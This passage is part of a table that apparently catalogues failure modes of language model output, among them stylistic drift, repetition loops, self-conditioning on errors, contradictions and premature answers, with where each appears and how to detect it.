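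| Stylistic drift | Early and late parts of a conversation | Depends on the user's messages | Comparing replies to a standard question |
| Style narrowing | Many separate outputs | Yes, by definition | Similarity scores set against human answers |
| Self-conditioning | The record of a long task | As a higher error rate, not one fixed error | Replacing the history with a correct one |
| Loop | One output | Often with greedy decoding, less with sampling | Counting repeated runs of words |
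| Contradiction | Two passages, perhaps far apart | Not necessarily | A search that must quote both passages |
| Answer given too early | The whole conversation | In some runs and not others | Repeating the task with the full request at once |
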